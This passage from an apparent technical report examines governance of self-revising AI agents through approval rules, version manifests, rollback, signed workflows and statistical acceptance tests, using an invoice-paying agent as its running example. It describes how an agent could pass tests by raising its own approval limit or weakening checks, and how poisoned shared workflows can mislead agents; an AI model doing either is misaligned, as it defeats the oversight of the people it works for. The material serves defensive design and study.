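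Stored experience can also go out of date. The researchers let each system learn 180 tasks on version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and then moved it to version 18.9. With its old workflows, SKILL.nb solved 111 tasks, about the same as the 110 it solved when starting from scratch on the new version. ReasoningBank did worse with its old lessons, solving 70 tasks compared with 90 without them.

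A further experiment removed parts of SKILL.nb and tested what was left on 258 harder tasks.

| Version of SKILL.nb | Tasks solved | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 38.4% | 3.3% |
| Without the checks | 32.6% | 18.6% |
| Written procedures only | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| Code only | 31.0% | 14.7% |

These results are relevant to the choice between written and enforced rules, although they measure success on websites, not how often a model disobeys an instruction. The version without checks had the most regressions. Turning every step into code was worse than leaving every step as text, probably because websites change and the code cannot adapt. On this evidence, the invoice company should enforce the comparison with the approval but could let the model read unfamiliar invoices.

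### When repeated editing makes an agent worse

An edit can pass its test and still contribute to a decline in performance. In one Self-Healing Harness run, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. The agent's advantage over the unmodified version fell from 0.017 to −0.016, even though every rule had passed when tested on its own. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have contradicted one another or competed for the model's attention, but their data do not distinguish between the two.

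*GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) studied this problem in agents that edit their own harness without access to correct answers. The agents worked through four series of tasks in which the task type changed without warning. After each change, the researchers tested the agents on separate tasks of both old and new types.

| Method | Final success rate | Change from the unedited agent | Times the average fell, out of 12 |
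|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited agent | 69.9% | – | 0 |
| RRSI | 67.9% | −2.0 points | 8 |
| Hermes+ | 70.3% | +0.4 points | 5 |
| Meta-Harness | 71.2% | +1.3 points | 4 |
| GEPA | 72.4% | +2.5 points | 3 |
| GUARD | 73.2% | +3.3 points | 0 |

Only RRSI, which rewrites the harness after reflecting on its failures, finished below the unedited agent, by 2 points, or about seven of 360 tasks. Clearer evidence comes from a series in which the second type of task required different habits from the first. After RRSI adapted to the second type, its success rate on the first fell by 20 points, or six of 30 tasks.

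Before each task, GUARD has a model turn the request into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. The model later grades the run against the checklist, with help from automatic checks of the software environment. The system then compares the grades from before and after the last accepted edit. In the simplest case, a requirement that the edit has just broken gets priority 2, one that the agent has never met gets 1, and one that it still meets gets 0. The model that writes the next edit can use these priorities to distinguish new failures from old ones. It can narrow a rule by adding a condition, such as "only if the supplier bills in instalments", instead of deleting the rule.

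An edited harness W′ replaces the current harness W only if

S(W′) − S(W) > H

where S is the average score over the test tasks and H is the sum of all significant drops on individual tasks, divided by the number of tasks. The left side already subtracts the losses from the gains. If every drop counts as significant, the gains must therefore be more than twice the losses.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues prove that the average score cannot fall under this rule as long as the test tasks stay the same. But the proof covers GUARD's own grades, not an outsider's judgment of success. They also ran all the competing methods themselves, and GUARD's lead over GEPA is about three tasks. On another benchmark, the 80.8% they report in the main comparison was the best result from five versions of GUARD tried on the same test tasks. The five versions averaged 77.1%, still above every competitor.

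GUARD and Self-Harness can both accept an edit that breaks something if it fixes enough elsewhere. Suppose an edit repairs nine payments and breaks two. Self-Harness would accept it if all 11 were in the same set of tasks and the other set did not get worse. GUARD would also accept it if its settings allowed two tasks to deteriorate, because the edit repairs more than twice as many payments as it breaks. Accepting the edit may be reasonable if the two broken payments are late instalments, but not if they now go out without approval. A company therefore needs some tests that an edit must pass however much it improves other results.

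### Who may propose a change and who may approve it

An agent can be good at proposing revisions, since a model can read far more traces than a person. But it should not approve them, because the easiest way to pass a test is often to weaken it. If an agent could edit its own permissions, it could make the run for invoice 208 pass by raising the approval limit from 5,000 to 8,000 euros. The payment would then need no approval, and the success rate would rise even though control over spending had got worse. A regression test would not reveal this if the same edit had changed what the test counts as correct. The agent also has no right to raise the limit, because the limit is part of the authority the accounts department gave it.

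Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping grading programs and logs outside the agent's sandbox so that the agent cannot alter them. The Self-Healing Harness follows the same principle. Its agent writes the rules but cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the replayed cases or the record of accepted rules. However, Tayebati and colleagues assume the agent does not try to get around these limits, and they did not test one that tries to.

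Their design also puts a proposed rule into effect during its trial, because its effects couldn't be measured otherwise. This is acceptable for a rule about how to search, but if the proposed rule were "treat a manager's verbal agreement as approval", the agent could send real money during the trial. The company should test such rules only on copies of the approvals system and the bank connection, and only after someone with authority over payments has agreed to the trial.

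Not every edit needs a person's approval. Automatic tests may be enough for an edit that clarifies a tool description and that the company can easily undo. Changes to permissions should go to whoever granted those permissions, and changes to tests to someone whose work is not judged by the agent's success rate. Self-Harness likewise says that higher-stakes edits need a stronger check than an unchanged pass rate. A second model could review proposals, but it has no authority to set company policy.

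Whoever approves an edit needs to see the exact change, the failures behind it and every case it breaks. Self-Harness records the failure each proposal targets, the part it edits, its expected effect and its risks. The proposing model writes the expected effect and the risks, so the approver should compare them with the test results. For the invoice code, those results include the two blocked instalments, and the finance manager has to decide whether one approval may cover several invoices.

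## Versions, approvals and rollback

Before the finance manager approves the new blocking code, the company has to establish exactly what she is approving. The code is only one part of the agent, and a later change to another part could invalidate the test results.

### What counts as a version

A **version** of an agentic system is the complete set of parts that a company deploys together, and the release manifest lists those parts. In Song's November 2026 paper *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, the manifest includes the rules the agent must obey, its prompts, the model, the tool definitions, the business definitions, the grading criteria, and the test scores for that combination. Suppose the provider withdraws the invoice agent's model while the company is preparing version 2. The two manifests might then differ as follows.

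| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 | Earlier results that no longer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider's March model | Provider's August model | Every test in which the model makes a choice |
| Instructions | Text A | Text A | None because of this part |
| Approval search | By supplier's name | By invoice number | Every test that includes the search |
| Blocking code | None | Compares invoice and amount | Every test with a payment above 5,000 euros |
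| Approval limit | 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros | None because of this part |
| Test cases | 60 past payments | The same 60, two with a new expected result | Any comparison of overall scores |

The instructions are the same in both versions, but the earlier tests showed only how the March model followed them. Tests of the blocking code on its own remain valid when the model changes, because the code compares invoice numbers and amounts without calling the model. This is another reason to put important rules in code.

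The provider's model is the hardest part to identify exactly, because the company can't inspect it. Gao (2026), in *AGENTEVAL*, notes that a provider's reply naming the expected model does not prove that the weights are unchanged. The company can only look for signs of a change, for example by running the same small set of tests every week and investigating any shift in the results.

### Test cases change too

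Suppose the finance manager decides that every instalment needs its own approval. The agent should then refuse the two instalments that the blocking code stopped, but two test cases list payment as the correct result. Once the company corrects those cases, the new code passes all 60, although nobody has improved it.

The score would have been the same if a developer had rewritten two awkward tests to get the code through. To show the difference, the company has to record that the finance manager had the authority to change the policy and did so before the tests changed. Song wants the owner of a policy to revise it before anyone changes the tests. Nobody may drop a failing case to get a release through. After any change to the cases, the old and new versions must both run on the revised set, or their scores are not comparable.

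An agent's measured success rate can depend on how success is defined. In Gao's data, 187 of 192 runs of a simulated customer-service agent passed a check of whether the agent had handled the customer's return correctly, while 177 passed the benchmark's own check, which covered everything the customer had asked for. A company that switched from the first check to the second would see the success rate fall even if the agent had not changed.

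AgentEval, the system Gao describes, gives test cases their own versions. A failed run can justify proposing a new case, but the case must give the right verdict on known good and bad examples, and somebody must approve it before use. Withdrawing a case blocks it from new runs but leaves its earlier results readable. AgentEval also separates what a test concluded at the time from whether that conclusion still supports a report today. To determine whether it does, AgentEval checks that the evidence is intact and still matches the run, the specification and the measuring software.

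To test this check, Gao altered the evidence from six runs in eight ways each. Checking hashes alone passed 36 of the 48 altered records, because the files were intact but no longer matched something else, such as the specification. The full check rejected all 48. Gao chose the alterations, so this does not show how well the check would catch others.

Nobody has yet observed the life cycle of a test case in practice. The study produced only two failed runs that might have led to new cases, and the system admitted neither because both lacked the customer reply it requires. The study also showed that checkers need versions. Gao, who works at Alibaba Cloud, found a mistake in the study's independent checker, and correcting it, without any new runs, changed whether a record was judged usable in six of 32 cases.

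### Approval for one exact version

Once the version is fixed, the finance manager can approve it. Pang and colleagues treat such an approval as a receipt r that names the approver, the action, the target, the version, the scope and the time, and records whether anyone has used it. If h identifies the exact state of the code, then

valid(r, h) ⇔ trusted approver ∧ right target ∧ version(r) = h ∧ action within scope ∧ not expired ∧ not used

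If anyone changes the code from h to h′, the approval lapses, even if the proposal keeps its name. Even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment voids the approval, because an exception for harmless changes would require someone to judge which changes are harmless, and that judgment could be wrong. Test results don't carry over either, since a test that h passed does not show that h′ would pass it. An approval for the test environment also does not authorise a release to customers.

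Pang and his co-authors audited the 50 records this procedure left on 26 work items at MewDesign over three days in July 2026. In the five cases described earlier, the procedure locked an exact version for testing, and three of those versions reached a test release.

The most informative episode concerns one of the three. At 05:59 somebody replied to the plan with the approval phrase and some extra text. The software rejected this, and work began only after a reply with the exact phrase at 08:03. By 14:16 the new code was running in the test environment, with evidence that it worked. At 14:59 a review led to a further change, which voided the approval and the evidence. An hour later, the reviewing agent found that the latest automatic tests were still for an earlier version of the project, so it stopped instead of relying on them.

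This is a single refusal of a stale approval, so it can't show how often stale approvals are refused. The system's main designer carried out the audit, which had no control group. Pang and his co-authors also note that the code can change in the moment between the check and the release, and that the agents post under a person's account, so the account name does not show whether a person or a program wrote a comment. For payments, the company should require a signature made with a key that no agent can use.

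For the invoice agent, h should be a fingerprint of the whole manifest. If it covered only the code, the company could switch from the March model to the August model and every approval would still appear valid.

### Redoing only the work that a change affects

A change can also invalidate work that the agent has already done. Suppose the company lowers the approval limit to 4,000 euros while 40 invoices are waiting for payment. The agent must recheck which invoices need approval, but it does not have to match them to their purchase orders again, because that step did not use the limit. The software needs a record of what each step relied on so that it can trace every decision based on the old limit.

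Salas tested this in Study 3 of MATRIX, the system that checks completion receipts. The agent again had to complete six tasks to take on a new supplier. After it had finished them all, a new privacy policy changed the evidence required for one, the data-processing agreement. MATRIX followed the recorded dependencies and repeated only that task. The control had no such records, so it repeated all six to be safe. Across three runs with different random seeds, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks in total and the control repeated 18. In every run, the final work complied with the new policy under both systems.

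The benefit was therefore less repeated work, and the result was no more correct. The sixfold difference follows from the design, in which the policy change affected one of six tasks. If it had affected all six, no work would have been saved. Salas wrote the case and told both systems about the new policy, so the study does not test whether MATRIX would detect a change on its own.

### Changes during a run

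Sometimes the change arrives while the agent is still working. For example, the furniture supplier might correct the bank account on invoice 208 while the agent is matching the invoice to its order. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) describes software for such cases that records which fields each step reads and which earlier steps it builds on. When the account number changes, the software stops any running step that read the old number, holds back waiting steps that depend on it, and repeats whatever the run still needs. The matching step read only the goods and the amount, so it continues.

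This decision is provisional, because a step may still read the changed field later. The software therefore checks each step again when the step finishes, and holds back any action that affects outside systems, such as a payment order, until the step passes this check.

Qi and his co-authors report that all 15,939 test runs ended with the same result as a complete restart. Most of these were load tests, but 300 tested awkward timing, such as a change arriving just before or just after the final check. In an application with ten steps, the software averaged 4.4 model calls after a change, compared with ten for a complete restart. The median time to finish fell only slightly, from 719 to 669 milliseconds, but the savings mattered more when many users were competing for the same computers.

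Users may also rarely change a task while an agent is working on it. In 118 of 5,825 recorded sessions with coding agents (2%), the agent was still visibly working when the user's next message was waiting, and not every message changes the task. An invoice run that takes 21 seconds will rarely need this software, but an agent that works for hours might.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

If the software detects that its records are incomplete, it can repeat extra work as a precaution. In tests by Qi and his co-authors, the software repeated 50% of the active work with complete records, 81.7% with half the records, and all of it with none. Salas likewise treats a full rerun as the safe choice when nobody has recorded the dependencies.

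A gap nobody knows about is more dangerous, because the software keeps outdated work and treats it as current. Suppose the invoice agent wrote "limit: 5,000 euros" in its notes last month and now consults the notes instead of the policy. When the company lowers the limit to 4,000 euros, the records don't link the policy to the agent's decisions, so the software leaves those decisions unchanged. An invoice for 4,500 euros then goes out without approval.

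This resembles an error that Song demonstrates with a small program that distributes electricity demand between two data centres. The demand is 600 kilowatts, one centre has room for 400, and the record for the other is missing. A common programming shortcut treats the missing record as zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts that may not exist. Song's corrected version reports that there is not enough evidence to answer. Software that tracks dependencies should report the same when a step's list is empty, unless there are grounds to believe that the step relied on nothing.

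Qi and colleagues reduce the risk by recording reads automatically instead of asking developers to declare them. Their software captured all six expected reads in one application and all 1,584 in another. But it records only what a step reads through the software's interface, and the old notes might reach the model by another route. The company can look for hidden dependencies by occasionally redoing all the work after a change and comparing the result with the selective method's. Any difference that chance does not explain suggests an unrecorded dependency.

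### Staged release and rollback

A **staged release** exposes a new version to more and more cases, so that faults appear before they can do much harm. Song begins by testing the code around the model, using prewritten model replies. The agent then works through 5% to 15% of the test cases, including every safety case, with the same model that the company will deploy. After that, it faces the full set of cases and simulated attacks. Finally, Song compares the old and new manifests on protected cases, which the developers have not used for tuning. If a developer looks at a protected case to find a fault, that case moves to the ordinary tests and a new protected case replaces it.

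Song uses invented numbers to show why the safety cases come early. A new prompt for an agent that approves product reviews raises the overall pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes three reviews that contain personal data. The safety cases block the release despite the higher pass rate.

After these tests, the new version handles a small share of real work. Song considers this necessary because simulated environments and graders can miss the same faults. The invoice company might let version 2 make 20 large payments while staff make the rest by hand. A trial this small limits the damage but is a poor way to find rare faults. If version 2 mishandles 1% of large payments, there is only an 18% chance that any of the 20 will go wrong.

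If version 2 fails, the company can return to version 1, which is called **rollback**. The company has to restore the whole manifest. If it removed the blocking code but kept the new search, it would be running an untested combination in which nothing stops the agent from paying when the search finds no approval. Rollback also brings back old faults, in this case the search that found approval 77.

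In this example, a full rollback is impossible because the provider has withdrawn the March model. Version 1 with the August model would be a new version that needs its own tests. The safer response is to switch off automatic payments and let staff take over. Song's review agent has a similar switch that keeps reviews unpublished until a person has read them.

Strict approval rules can delay an emergency rollback. Under the rule that Pang and his co-authors propose, each approval can be used only once, so the company would need a new one to restore version 1. If version 2 fails on a Saturday night, nobody may be available to give it. The finance manager should therefore approve the rollback to version 1 when approving the release of version 2.

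### What rollback cannot undo

The company can restore its old instructions and code within minutes, but this does not recover money already paid. If version 2 has paid a supplier twice, the company needs a **compensating action**, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. It could ask for a refund or deduct the duplicate payment from the next invoice.

To find all the affected payments, the company needs to know which version made each one. Song's run manifest provides this by linking each run to its release manifest, inputs and trace. The compensating action needs its own permission and trace, since an agent that requests the same refund twice causes another error. The compensating action can also fail if the supplier refuses or has gone bankrupt.

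If the company owes the money for invoice 208, a refund would be pointless. The finance manager could accept the payment afterwards, which would settle the matter with the supplier. The trace should still show that the agent paid without approval.

Some effects have no compensating action. If the negotiating agent emails its price limit to a supplier, a second email can't undo the disclosure. Qi and colleagues' software therefore blocks a run unless its irreversible effects have special handling. Where possible, a workflow should place irreversible steps last, after every check that could stop them.

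### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market or into service. Article 43 requires a new assessment if a new version involves a **substantial modification**.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For an agent that screens job applicants, correcting a spelling mistake in a rejection letter would not qualify, but starting to use the agent to decide which employees to dismiss would change its purpose. Replacing the agent's model is a less clear case because the definition does not mention models. It depends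 on whether the new model affects, for instance, the agent's accuracy or people's ability to oversee it, and the provider needs test results for both models to judge this. The Act also instructs the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying these rules.

Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after release, changes pre-determined by the provider are not substantial modifications as long as the technical documentation for the first assessment covers them. It is debatable whether an agent "continues to learn" if its weights stay fixed and only its workflow changes. The provider may not need to settle this, because the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned. But a promise to improve the agent regularly would hardly be enough, since the Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical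 measures that keep the system compliant. A provider could specify which instructions may change, within what limits, and which tests each revision must pass.

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. An employer that buys the screening agent and rewrites its selection criteria could therefore become responsible for the assessment.

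Release manifests help with these questions because they show what has changed. The company should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it assessed, because twenty small revisions can add up to a substantial modification even if none seemed substantial on its own.

### Workflows received from others

A company may also adopt a workflow that others developed, in which case it has no manifests or traces of its own to judge it by. Some systems collect traces from many agents in a shared repository, derive workflows from them and offer the workflows to everyone. An intruder who controls the repository could delete the approval step from an invoice workflow, and the altered workflow would still look plausible.

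*Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) proposes that each agent sign its traces before uploading them. An agent that downloads a workflow also downloads some of the traces behind it and checks their signatures. It then has a language model compare each step of the workflow with the traces. The agent accepts a step only if the share of relevant traces that support it exceeds a set threshold and the order of steps also matches the traces. To save time, the agent fetches traces only for the workflow branch it is about to follow.

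In one experiment, the attack cut a model's accuracy from 83.5% to 10.4% by reordering the steps of workflows for mathematical problems. The defence detected 80% of altered workflows on average and rejected about 15% of sound ones. Elsewhere, the paper gives a slightly lower detection rate, about 77.5%, for what appears to be the same setup. The experiments used small models on mathematics, programming and fact-checking tasks, and none of the workflows moved money.

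An agent can sign a false trace, so Li and colleagues assume that most contributing agents are honest. They acknowledge that a larger group of dishonest agents could upload false traces that support one another. Signatures also can't show that a workflow suits the receiving company. If the other contributors let their agents pay up to 10,000 euros without approval, their genuine traces will support a workflow that pays invoice 208 without approval. The company should therefore treat an outside workflow as a proposed new version, with its own manifest, tests and approval.

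## What repeated acceptance tests can prove

Suppose the invoice company keeps revising its agent after version 2. The agent's hardest job is matching vaguely described goods to purchase orders, and it gets 70% of these matches right. Every week a model proposes new instructions for this step. The company scores them on 200 invoices for which staff know the correct purchase order, and keeps them if they score higher than the current instructions.

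### Why keeping the higher score fails

Suppose the first 20 revisions are useless, so every version's true accuracy is 70%. The measured scores still vary, because the company draws different invoices each time and the model answers partly by chance. The standard error of a score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3.2 points. The first revision has an even chance of beating the current version's recorded score. The second is accepted only if it has the highest of three scores, which has a probability of 1/3, and revision k only if it has the highest of k + 1. Ignoring ties, the expected number of acceptances is

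1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/21 ≈ 2.6

and the best score averages about 76%. The company's records therefore show a gain of some six points from two or three good revisions, when nothing has improved. Each of these acceptances is a **false acceptance**: the company adopted a revision that brings no real improvement because its score was high by chance. The same luck can let in revisions that do harm.

Testing each revision for significance reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the company accepts a useless revision 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of accepting at least one in 20 independent tests of useless revisions.

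*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this happens with real models. Small language models solved school mathematics problems while another model rewrote their instructions, and a simple rule kept every rewrite that scored higher on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 rewrites per run. On 120 other problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted rewrites showed no improvement. The smallest model lost about five points of accuracy, while the changes in the two larger ones were within the noise. Each model had only three runs, and 120 problems are too few to detect small improvements, but the rule clearly accepted far too many rewrites.

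Self-Harness and GUARD use stricter rules than this one, but they too compare observed scores without limiting the chance of a false acceptance.

### Fresh data and an error budget

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false acceptances to three causes. A company that tests several revisions at once and keeps the best tends to pick one that scored well by luck. Testing in many rounds gives revisions more chances to pass by luck. If the company reuses its test cases, later revisions can adapt to them.

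Fresh test data removes only the last cause. The company draws the test cases after finishing the revision, so the revision cannot depend on them. In the example of the 20 useless revisions, the noise in each score was already independent, so fresh invoices would not have prevented any of the false acceptances.

Reusing test cases can do more damage than repeated luck, however. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the extreme example of a version that passes every time because it decides correctly on every stored test case, but decides wrongly on everything else. An agent could become more like this version without any intention to cheat if the model that proposes revisions is repeatedly shown which test cases failed.

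An **error budget** deals with repeated testing. The company sets a total risk α for the whole sequence, say 5%, and gives each test a share of it. One possible schedule gives test number k

α_k = 6α / (π²k²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never add up to more than α, however many tests follow. The first test gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the twentieth 0.0076%. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false acceptance stays below 5%, even if the tests are not independent. ZayxShawn objects that error budgets require the number of tests in advance, which is true if the company divides 5% equally among 20 tests, but not with this schedule.

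The count k must include every test the company starts. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires the software to reserve α_k before it reveals any results, and to count failed and interrupted tests. If the company restarted the count at k = 1 every January, it would take on a new 5% risk each year.

### Tests that can stop early

In an ordinary significance test, the number of cases is fixed in advance. If the company checks the result after every ten invoices and stops as soon as it looks good, a useless revision gets many chances to pass. With an **anytime-valid** test, the company can check after every case and stop whenever it likes.

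ZayxShawn's test works like a bet. The old and new versions process the same invoices, and the test ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The evidence M starts at 1, and the company stakes half of it on the new version for each remaining invoice. M is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version got the invoice right and by 0.5 if the old version did. If the revision is useless, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

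M is an example of an **e-process**, a measure of evidence that starts at 1, never becomes negative and cannot grow on average when the revision is useless. Ville's inequality limits how high it can climb by luck:

P(sup M_t ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

Here M_t is the evidence after t cases, and sup M_t is the highest level it ever reaches. The reason is the same as in a fair game where nobody can go into debt. If players who start with 1 euro reached 20 euros more than one time in 20, and stopped there, they would average more than 1 euro, so the game would not be fair.

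With α = 5%, the company accepts the revision once M reaches 20. If the invoices run out first, it keeps the old version. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. To combine the test with the error budget, the company replaces α with α_k. It then accepts the twentieth revision once M reaches about 13,160, which would happen after 24 wins in a row.

The size of the stake determines which improvements the test can find. With a stake of one half, M tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. If a good revision wins 60% of them, M has less than an even chance of ever reaching 20, however many invoices the company tries. With a smaller stake, the test would find this revision, but more slowly.

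### One revision or the whole sequence

PACE, published in June 2026, applies this test to each revision at the 5% level. ZayxShawn says that the bound covers a single revision, not the whole run. With 20 useless revisions, the company could expect up to one false acceptance. The theorem also assumes that a useless revision is no more likely to win than to lose on the test cases, which may be untrue if earlier results on the same cases influenced the revision.

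In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, so that deleting it was the only large improvement available. In five runs with each of two models, the "higher score" rule accepted about three revisions per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement. In every run, PACE accepted the deletion and nothing else. A paired test with a fixed number of cases did equally well, so early stopping was not what prevented the errors.

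The Statistical Gödel Machine covers the whole sequence. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues, who first published their version in October 2025 and have since revised it, replace the proof with a statistical test. Let H_k mean that revision k brings no improvement, and A_k that the system accepts it. Their theorem states that

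P(H_k and A_k both hold for at least one k) ≤ δ

where δ is the total error budget. It assumes that each test respects its share of the budget given everything that happened before, and that no revision can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. If the measure of success also stays the same, the system's true performance never falls, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

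Wu and colleagues tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on the settings of a numerical integration program, where they could calculate every version's true performance. They simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds. A rule based only on a quick trial on eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of the sequences, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine made none. The Statistical Gödel Machine also produced a slightly better final program, which solved 77.7% of tasks compared with 75.8% for the quick-trial rule, but it needed almost nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% limit on each revision also made no false acceptances, and it needed fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

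In a second simulation, the budget for the whole sequence did reduce errors. With the limit per revision, 3% to 4% of sequences had a false acceptance, compared with at most 0.2% with the budget. But nearly all the false acceptances the budget prevented were of revisions that had no effect, and it rejected enough good revisions to leave the system worse off.

Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. It accepted one change, which gained 11.9 points on 25,000 test draws. It rejected a second, which had scored 0.4 points higher in development but won 401 disagreements and lost 405 in the test. Two decisions are too few to estimate long-run error rates, as they acknowledge. Their revised paper no longer counts some acceptances in the earlier experiments as certified, because the recorded evidence doesn't support them.

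*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds the same kind of test into a larger agent system. Sengupta points out that a revision can change the situations the agent encounters, and so the data that later tests rely on, which the simpler designs don't address. The design requires extra evidence to allow for this, but Sengupta states that nobody has proved the combination safe when the agent proposes its own revisions. With the live system's full set of mechanisms, one model solved four more of 52 software-repair tasks and another solved five more, in single runs. These results are not evidence for the acceptance test, because Sengupta left it out of the live system to save time.

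### Reusing the same test cases

Fresh test cases take a lot of work when staff have to determine the right answers. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, from September 2026, presents a method called REUSE that uses one set of cases for the whole sequence of revisions. It shows the proposer only whether each revision was accepted, never its score or the cases it failed.

This limits what the proposer can learn about the test cases. Suppose the company has tested 19 revisions, one per round, and accepted three. The three acceptances could have fallen in 969 different combinations of rounds. Given one such history, the next revision no longer depends on the test cases in any other way. REUSE therefore divides the error budget among all the possible histories. With one revision per round, the share for round t after p acceptances is

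α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of possible histories, here 969.

The table compares four rules when the old and new versions disagree on 40 of the 200 invoices. It shows how many of the 40 the new version must win, with the resulting gain in score in brackets. The last column assumes three earlier acceptances. REUSE uses half of each share for the acceptance test and half for estimating total progress.

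| Rule | First revision | Twentieth revision |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score wins | 21 (1 point) | 21 (1 point) |
| 5% test for each revision | 26 (6 points) | 26 (6 points) |
| Budget α_k, fresh invoices each time | 27 (7 points) | 33 (13 points) |
| REUSE, same invoices each time | 29 (9 points) | 38 (18 points) |

By the twentieth round, a test that reuses the same 200 invoices can confirm only a very large improvement. With 10,000 invoices and the same rate of disagreement, REUSE could detect gains of about three points.

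Sun and her co-authors tested REUSE on software that predicts the type of forest growing on a piece of land. In each run, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. The researchers did 30 runs for each size of test set and used a separate set of 50,000 cases to identify false acceptances. The figures below are for runs with 2,000 reused test cases.

| Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain |
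|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| 5% test for each revision, similar to PACE | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| 5% divided equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

REUSE probably beat the equal division because it uses much of its budget in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 test cases the gap narrowed, with the equal division at 6.9 points and REUSE at 7.2. There were no false acceptances in 30 runs, but by the rule of three this is consistent with errors in up to about 10% of runs. The experiment therefore can't confirm the 5% guarantee, which depends on the proof.

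The proof fails if information about the test cases leaks to the proposer. Trace-based oversight creates this risk because whoever writes a revision usually starts by reading traces of failed runs. Those traces must come from invoices that are not in the acceptance test.

### How large the improvement is, and what it must not break

A test can also put a lower limit on the size of an improvement. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, also from September, separate the tasks an agent used to fail from those it used to complete. If Z is the agent's failure rate, L the gain from former failures, measured as a share of all tasks, and D the average change, up or down, on former successes, then

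total gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D

The invoice agent fails on 30% of its matches. Suppose a revision raises the overall success rate by 6 points by repairing failures, and changes the success rate on the other 70% of invoices by 5 points on average. If all of that change is for the worse, it lowers the overall success rate by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, so the revision gains at least 2.5 points overall.

The rule accepts a revision only if the lower limit on its improvement is still positive after subtracting possible measurement errors. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most β, then with a probability of at least 1 − β, the total improvement is at least the sum of the lower limits. The company has to collect new reference data after each acceptance, because the new version fails on different tasks.

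A safeguard needs a different kind of test, because every version should meet a fixed limit, whether or not it improves on the one before. For example, the company may want the agent to pay without approval in fewer than one case in 1,000. Sun, Zeng and Wang designed such a test in October 2026 for AI agents that analyse data. Their limit applies to the agent's rate of false positives, such as declaring a useless product feature effective. Each time someone proposes a version, the software freezes it, simulates new data with no real effect, and counts how often the version still reports one. The new version goes into use only if the upper confidence bound on this rate is within the limit in every simulated scenario.

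With an error budget of the same 1/k² form, the chance of ever deploying a version that exceeds the limit stays below 0.5%, no matter how many versions people or agents propose.

The check was tested on two agents, with 20 runs of ten revisions each. One agent judged whether a generic drug delivers the same dose as the original, and the other whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Without the check, false-positive rates rose as high as 9.8% and 18.3%. With it, none exceeded 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with perfect selection. In one run, the shopping agent proposed looking at its data daily, which would have raised its false-positive rate to 17%. The check rejected this revision. The agent then developed a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence, and this passed.

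### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

A bound on any error in the whole sequence can be so strict that the agent stops improving. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, published in November, therefore tolerate some errors and limit their expected share:

E[F / max(R, 1)] ≤ q

R is the number of accepted revisions, and F is the number of those that make the agent worse by at least a chosen tolerance ε. Each time the TRUST method accepts a revision, the standard of evidence for later tests rises more slowly than it otherwise would.

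The guarantee is much weaker. In the experiments, q was 30% and ε was 10 points, so on average up to 30% of accepted revisions could have lowered the agent's score by 10 points or more, and the guarantee didn't limit how many lowered it by 9. Because TRUST reuses test cases, its proof also assumes that a revision with a true loss of 10 points will still show a loss of at least 8 on cases used before. Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating from data how large this allowance should be.

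The experiments compared TRUST with other rules on three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. The results are averages over all six combinations.

| Rule | Final gain | Accepted revisions that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score wins | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, two variants | 0 and 2.8 points | 0% |
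| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

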